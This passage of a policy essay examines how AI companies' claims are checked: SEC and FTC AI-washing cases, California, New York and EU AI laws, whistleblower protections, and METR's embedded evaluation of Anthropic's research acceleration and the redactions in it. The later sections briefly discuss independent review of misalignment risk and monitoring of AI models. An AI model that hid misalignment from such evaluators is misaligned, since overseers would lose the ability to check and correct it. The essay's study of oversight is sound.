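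Even so, the SEC charged Presto only under provisions that don't require proof of intent, and imposed no fine. It cited the company's poor finances and cooperation, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). Fining a struggling company mostly hurts the shareholders it misled, so leniency made sense. But fines do little to deter a start-up that stakes everything on a false claim, because if it fails, it will have no money left to pay them.

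### Fewer cases from the SEC, more from shareholders

The SEC now brings far fewer cases of all kinds. It filed 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 and 456 in fiscal 2025, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). In the year to September 2026 it filed 348, 40% fewer than in fiscal 2024, and obtained $343 million in civil penalties (SEC, 2026).

A government shutdown in autumn 2025 explains part of the fall. But Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026) counts 60 actions from April to June 2026, against an average of 143 in the same months of earlier years, and concludes that the decline is structural. The SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Wealth Professional's *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency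 refocuses on fraud* reports five new actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries in the first half of fiscal 2026, the fewest for any such period in at least 16 years.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the number of cases is not the best measure of success. Two-thirds of the agency's new standalone cases in 2026 named at least one individual, and a few cases against executives might deter more than many small corporate fines. But the SEC brings so few cases against listed companies that an executive could reasonably expect it never to investigate.

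The agency still brings cases over AI claims. In August 2026 it settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, an average of roughly $1,300 each. SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) lists alleged misstatements about the company's revenue projections, valuation and customer demand. According to the complaint, GenesisAI also described non-binding memoranda with other companies as partnerships (SEC).

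David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, links the scrutiny to investors' fears of a bubble fed by circular deals. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the Reuters report did not name any company or deal under examination.

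Shareholders are filing more AI-related lawsuits. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 suits made up 13% of the main category of suits but 73% of the fall in market value that Cornerstone links to that category ($385 billion of $529 billion). These amounts reflect the drop in share prices when the alleged truth came out, and are usually far more than companies end up paying.

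Lawsuits could have increased without companies lying more, because investors sue after prices fall and AI shares have become much larger and more volatile. Cornerstone's category is also broad. Only seven of the 15 suits in 2026 concerned AI development, and five involved data centers. But Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*, cites a count of 51 AI-related class actions in five years, most of which included allegations that a company had overstated or misrepresented its AI. Weiner, a lawyer who works on such cases, says the newer ones focus less on whether the AI exists and more on whether it improves the company's profits.

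### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what companies tell their customers. It can act against a claim that would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects the decision to buy, without having to prove intent. In 2025, for example, it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text.

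The FTC began more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Many of its recent cases involve claims made to businesses, so developers can't assume that only consumers are protected. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied misleading sales material for others to use.

The Federal Trade Commission's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It orders the company to stop, and can then seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of the order. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also took away its quickest way of winning refunds for customers.

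In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. These demands are not accusations, but they let the FTC compare what developers tell customers about safety with the developers' own incident records, a comparison customers cannot make themselves.

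### Laws written for AI risk

General fraud law requires a buyer, a sale or a customer, but the newer AI laws cover statements about danger even when nobody has bought anything.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
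| False statements it covers | Statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Includes risk summaries and incident reports to the state | Information supplied to the European Commission on request |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's good-faith exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards block nearly all attempts to get help with biological weapons. If it based this on a careful test, the exception should protect it even if someone later gets through. If it ran no test, sincerity alone would not be enough. The law's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or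 seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it excludes a false statement about a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable user.

The RAISE Act will also require developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This should make it harder to drop a commitment without telling anyone. A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their directors a quarterly summary of staff reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues point out that investors could later use those summaries to argue that a company knew its public statements were false. That risk might tempt managers to keep the summaries bland.

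State AI laws face opposition in court and in Washington. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them. xAI is fighting a California law on disclosing training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend that law, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality, and xAI has appealed.

The EU's fines are the largest, but they mostly enforce duties concerning documents for regulators and business customers. A developer that exaggerates in a launch post would more likely face action under the EU's ordinary consumer law.

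### Are the fines large enough?

A fine deters a false statement only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is larger than the gain. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large US companies come to light. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The paper compares how much fraud emerged at those companies and at others.

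If the chance of being penalized were one in three, Delphia's $225,000 penalty would outweigh only gains below $75,000. Now suppose a large developer has annual revenue of $47 billion, the rate Anthropic reported in May 2026, and would lose $100 million in profit because admitting a safety problem would delay a launch.

| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Expected cost at a one-in-three chance | Chance of a fine needed to outweigh the gain |
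|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.33 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| AI Act | $1.4 billion | $470 million | 7% |

The comparison makes all three laws look stronger than they are, because regulators don't punish every falsehood that comes to light and seldom impose the maximum penalty. California could count several false statements as separate violations, but even if the developer was certain to be caught, the fines would exceed this gain only if there were more than 100 violations. For a listed company, a shareholder suit is a greater threat than these penalties, particularly if it concerns a prospectus.

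Executives' gains and losses also differ from their company's. A chief executive may get a bonus for a successful launch, while shareholders pay the fine years later. Cases against individuals can correct this, because the person who made the claim can be banned from running companies or sent to prison.

### Warnings that protect the company

Lawyers have the same reason to add warnings to a listed company's annual reports as to its prospectus, because exaggerating a danger seldom leads to a lawsuit. Shareholders can sue if a company's false statement leads them to sell for too little. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court case behind the test of probability and size, shareholders had sold after their company falsely denied that it was discussing a merger. But shareholders who sold because of an exaggerated danger would have to prove that the company knew the danger was smaller, which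 is difficult when experts disagree.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while 7% did the reverse.

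Legal caution cannot explain all of these warnings, because even companies that don't use AI can suffer AI-assisted fraud or lose business to a competitor that uses it. But their content fits the idea that companies write them to protect themselves. In a sample of 50 companies, the average report had 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition and five on harm to society, and none mentioned dangerous capabilities. The largest technology companies tended to attribute harm to outsiders who might misuse their products. The researchers also found much boilerplate, although they did not measure how common it was.

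*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a wider range of public documents. It checked annual reports, AI policies and other documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none. The paper estimates that the same is true of 62% of the top 1,000, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. The two studies are compatible because they count different things. A company that warns only that it might fall behind its rivals in AI counts as mentioning an AI risk in the first study, but not as mentioning any of the 24 in the second.

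Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' statements with the judgements of 272 experts. 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, which the experts ranked among the most severe risks. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly listed at the time. A company that doesn't mention a risk may still be addressing it, so readers cannot use these documents to find out which companies take the worst risks seriously.

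Companies are quicker to announce good news about AI than bad news. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 filings about AI that listed companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to report specific events. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. This is partly because the SEC's form has an entry for serious cyberattacks, which companies must report within four business days, but none for AI failures. Strauss and colleagues propose adding one. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a milder proposal that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. According to EconoTimes, this was a recommendation to the SEC and did not bind companies.

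### When support for caution leads to a lawsuit

Publicly taking a danger seriously can also create legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

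The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed. Four companies might all favour a slowdown because they have seen the same evidence. US law also generally protects businesses that jointly ask the government for a rule. An executive who publicly promises to slow down if rivals do the same is in a weaker position, because the promise sounds more like an offer to those rivals.

The companies' leaders had already disagreed about how much antitrust law restricts them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without that guidance, cautious lawyers may advise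 executives not to say when they would slow down, even though saying so would help the public judge how serious they think the danger is.

### What employees know

Presto's executives knew that people were entering the orders, and dozens of Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the public did. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the media (13%), industry regulators (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

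Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards made employees more likely to come forward. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, and the researchers found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how often employees knew and said nothing.

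The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only in cases with penalties above $1 million. Someone who had reported Delphia, Global Predictions or Presto would have received nothing. The SEC's recent AI cases therefore give employees little financial reason to come forward.

### OpenAI's agreements with its staff

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

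Two months later, *The Washington Post* published a letter in which whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's other agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

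The SEC's whistleblower rule applies even to private companies. In 2023 one such company, the energy firm Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to give up whistleblower rewards. A penalty of that size would not worry a large AI developer, but losing the agreements might, because they can keep many people silent.

### Who has protection, and for what

Federal law protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to the SEC. Employees of listed companies are also protected when they report it to a manager, and Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company went public. Employees can also give trade secrets to the government in confidence if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. All these protections depend on a suspected breach of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and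 Google DeepMind objected in an open letter that many of the AI risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn what developers do not publish. SB 53 followed three months later and provides some of this protection. It covers employees who report a developer's activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

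The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a published risk claim is false would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 protects reports to managers and government officials, but not to journalists. That restriction keeps dangerous details out of the press, but it leaves an employee with few options if officials ignore a warning.

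EU rules are broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law in May 2025 that would protect AI workers who report violations or serious dangers.

None of the AI-specific laws offers whistleblowers a financial reward. If California paid them 30% of its maximum fine, an employee could receive at most $300,000 for exposing one violation. A senior researcher at a leading developer may hold unvested shares worth many times that.

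## Outside evaluators with access to company data

Evaluators who can read a developer's internal records may catch a misleading claim without an employee risking their career. But the developer usually picks the evaluators and decides what they may see and publish, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The best measurement of this effect comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

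### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions. An audit team may take on at most 15 factories a year, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its licence for an inaccurate report. But audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

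Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test different terms. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose half for a scheme with four parts:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
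- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

An auditor who faked the readings on five visits would have had a 67% chance of facing at least one of these back-checks.

Under the old terms, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new terms cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the terms rather than from better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. These were most at risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

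Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so they could not say which part mattered most. They also warned that the results may not apply to other industries. One obstacle in AI is that there is no agreed way to measure many of the things developers make claims about, such as how much AI speeds up their research, whereas an agency can measure a factory's emissions again.

### What counts as twice as fast

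Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach it. A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as "one would see in two years at baseline".

The baseline for the doubling is both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic wrote this standard itself, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on changes to it.

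Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the training methods. If each supplied half of the old growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, growth from better methods has to triple for the total to double.

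Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't increase, tripling the output takes nine times as much work. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, but thinks the figure may now be nearer ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, treated this as very loose evidence. A company could quote "12 times" or "twice" for the same month, depending on whether it wanted to sound fast or cautious.

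### Two versions of the August report

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

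METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied progress at 1.97 times the old pace. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The estimate was so close to the threshold that a very small error would put the true figure above it.

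Zinner reports that most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who studied the question leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In support of that view, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high, and it was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. If so, part of the 1.97 might not count towards a threshold that concerns automation. Researchers could still call the crossing plausible while thinking it unlikely, for example if they put the chance at 35%.

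### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a broader study on the same day, November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for analysing the data.

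METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
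| Combined benchmark score | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same score, other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same score, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The last figure has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

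METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before.

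Outsiders could check some of the work. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's published graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted the points well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain, and only someone with access could have supplied them.

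### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic was revising its own account during the same two weeks, as it prepared to sell shares. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph in the prospectus and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
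| November 2 | First amendment | It had already failed to notice one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two statements can both be true because the system card concerns one model, while the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy also allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met based on a forecast. That rule makes sense because a benchmark score arrives after the research that produced it, so a company that waited for a clear trend would always act late.

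But a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. These forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader had to notice an amended paragraph in a very long filing.

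### Why the accounts differed

Anthropic had the same data when it wrote both August versions, so new data cannot explain the difference between them. It told METR that the figure could plausibly exceed two, but told the public only that it was less than two. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out a doubt that the company had put in writing. That fits the definition of shading, although the evidence does not show why Anthropic left the doubt out.

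Secrecy is a weak explanation for this omission. Anthropic had good reason to keep the underlying indicators from rivals, but a rival would have learned little more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". A stronger argument for secrecy is that news of a doubling might have pushed competitors to hurry, but Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 figure three months later.

It isn't clear that Anthropic stood to gain from a lower figure. Investors might have welcomed a doubling, even if regulators reacted badly. Declaring the threshold met also would not have forced the company to stop its research. Zinner describes the main consequences as plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and improve security and safety tests. The policy also recommends stricter steps for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to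 following" alone. A company determined to hide the private estimate is unlikely to have given it to an outside evaluator that could report the difference.

Late data and legal caution are both good explanations for the change to the prospectus. The original warned of a possible failure to notice acceleration, and the November 2 amendment admitted that this failure had already happened. A careful lawyer would want that correction after the lawsuit over Facebook's warnings about data misuse. Anthropic also knew that METR was about to publish, and anyone suing over the shares could have used a prospectus that was vaguer than an outside report on the same subject.

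All the changes made the acceleration sound more serious, but they came within 15 days and concerned the same question. They are closer to one correction made in stages than to several independent ones, so they are weak evidence of bias. Dated drafts and editors' comments would be better evidence of motive, but nobody has published them.

### Who can veto, edit, redact or delay

METR worked for Anthropic under several sets of terms in 2026. For its September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire, one interview and ten working days to try the model (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit METR's summary before it appeared in the system card, though METR approved the final text.

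A month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but Anthropic made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

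Publishing such a harsh judgement counts in Anthropic's favour. But a veto can still do harm, because readers may never learn that a review was blocked, as with the unpublished antidepressant trials.

In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for a team from METR, which would have access like an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic gave up the power to veto METR's reports but can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and weaker publication rights. In mid-November OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

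| Work | Developer's power over the text | What readers can learn about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1, September | Could edit the summary | That Anthropic had the opportunity to edit |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October | Could veto or redact | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's acceleration study, November | Could redact any non-public information | Whether it did, and whether the findings depended on what it cut |
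| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Depends on each agreement |

A request to delay publication matters more as research speeds up. If research moves twice as fast, a three-month delay covers as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

The right to describe redactions proved valuable in November, when METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

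Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that they protected details that could help competitors move faster. That is a serious reason, since the same details might speed up the research that Anthropic and METR both worry about. But METR said the redactions meant readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

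In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the acceleration study, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate. Readers could also tell good evaluators from ones that favor the companies, which is difficult when both publish only a verdict. Cotra adds that many of the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so evaluators should look for new evidence instead of just checking those claims.

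METR was allowed to discuss the evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It published its original review with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

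### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's embedded staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Amodei had used the same comparison in September, when he promised to let evaluators in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to do that job.

METR has less authority over Anthropic than federal examiners have over a US bank. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. They can inspect its books and question its staff under oath, and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic invited METR and could decline individual requests for information during the acceleration study. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and did not have the access to do so. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot order Anthropic to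 do anything.

The evidence on evaluators' independence is mixed. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially, but friendships can also make someone reluctant to be harsh. However, METR criticised three sections of Anthropic's risk reports in one year, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do.

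Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR does not depend on fees from the companies it evaluates, but it still needs their permission to study internal models. An evaluator might soften a finding to keep that access, and nobody outside could detect it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a commitment to keep the embedded evaluators even if competitors do not follow, but a voluntary commitment can end when the company's leaders or finances change.

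One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it publishes its conclusions, while their findings are normally secret. Examiners' legal power also doesn't guarantee a good result. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

### Making access compulsory

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A committee could demand the full version of METR's study and read it in private, which would address Anthropic's objection about rivals as long as nobody leaked it. The committee could also ask for the drafts that would show why the public August report was less candid than the private one.

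A subpoena would obtain only the documents that exist on one date, and a company could dispute it in court for months. Few legislators have staff who can judge an analysis of training data. If companies expected more subpoenas, their researchers might write less down, much as publishing meeting transcripts made new members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee more cautious.

A law could instead give evaluators continuing access. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. But the Act's rules for these models apply mainly to those on the European market, so the Commission would find it harder to examine models that developers use only for their own research, which mattered most in the dispute over acceleration.

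Lawmakers could model the rest on the Gujarat scheme. A regulator could assign evaluators instead of letting developers pick them, although random assignment would be difficult because so few groups can do this work. A small levy could fund the evaluators. A levy of 0.01% on annual revenue of $47 billion would raise $4.7 million, enough to pay nearly 12 full-time evaluators $400,000 each. METR's acceleration study took only about half a year of one person's time.

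Back-checks would help most where evidence is redacted. A second group, also bound to secrecy, could repeat a random fifth of the first evaluator's analyses from the raw data and publish whether its results matched. Readers would no longer have to trust a single organisation, and rivals would learn nothing. The same group could rule on whether each redaction was necessary, which the developer now decides for itself.

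Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because no agency can recheck acceleration the way it can recheck smoke. But evaluators could record forecasts of the next models' scores, and a regulator could compare those forecasts with the results a year later. The Gujarat auditors' reports also went to an authority that could close a factory, which is probably why the factories cut their pollution. Unless someone has comparable power over AI developers, better evaluation would make their claims more accurate without necessarily making their models safer.
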